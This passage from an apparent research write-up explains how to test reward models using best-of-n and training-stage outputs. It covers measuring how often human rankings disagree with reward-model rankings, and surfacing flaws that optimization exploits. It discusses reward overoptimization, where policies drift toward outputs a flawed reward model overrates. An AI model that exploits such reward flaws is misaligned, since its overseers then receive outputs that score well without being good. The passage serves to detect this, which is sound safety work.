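For example, the developer might sample 256 responses to each of 200 prompts. For each prompt, they keep the first response, the one the reward model scores highest among the first 16, and the one it scores highest among all 256. The reward model's scores therefore can't fall from the first to the second to the third. People then compare the three without knowing the scores or how the developer chose them. Whenever they prefer the response chosen from a smaller set, the reward model has inverted the pair, unless it gave both the same score.

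Suppose people prefer the best-of-16 response to the first one sampled for 78% of prompts, but prefer the best-of-256 response to the first one for only 65%. Response quality probably peaked somewhere between 16 and 256. The developer should use enough prompts to distinguish such a drop from chance. With 200 prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a 13-point difference.

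Reading the winners is also an efficient way to find unknown flaws. If 2% of outputs have a flaw that the reward model scores above everything else, 20 ordinary outputs will contain fewer than one flawed output on average, while 20 best-of-64 winners will contain about 15. Once developers recognise the flaw, they can remove it from some winners and insert it into some sound answers. This gives them new pairs with a known order, which they can use to test later reward models without repeating the search.

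Wen and colleagues' results give some support for testing reward models on high-quality responses. A reward model's accuracy best predicted the results of reinforcement learning when measured on pairs of one response ranked near the top and one ranked near the middle. For best-of-n sampling, accuracy on pairs of one middling and one poor response was a better predictor. Drawing the test responses from the policy being trained did not reliably improve prediction, but these were ordinary samples. Nobody seems to have tested whether adding optimized outputs would help.

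Even a large best-of-n search covers only what the original policy might write. Reinforcement learning changes the policy at each step, so training can reach outputs that the original policy would almost never produce. The ladder should therefore include outputs from several stages of a trial training run. The developer should report the inversion rate for these optimized outputs separately, because they are included to expose the reward model's mistakes and will make it look worse than it is on ordinary work.

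Each extension also goes out of date, because the repaired reward model will have different extremes that people have to rank as well. Gao and colleagues estimated the effect of collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model *k* times during training, at equal distances. If α and β stayed the same each time, the final gold score would rise by β*d* log *k*, so each doubling of the number of rounds would add the same amount. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and expected the formula to fail once the rounds became too short.
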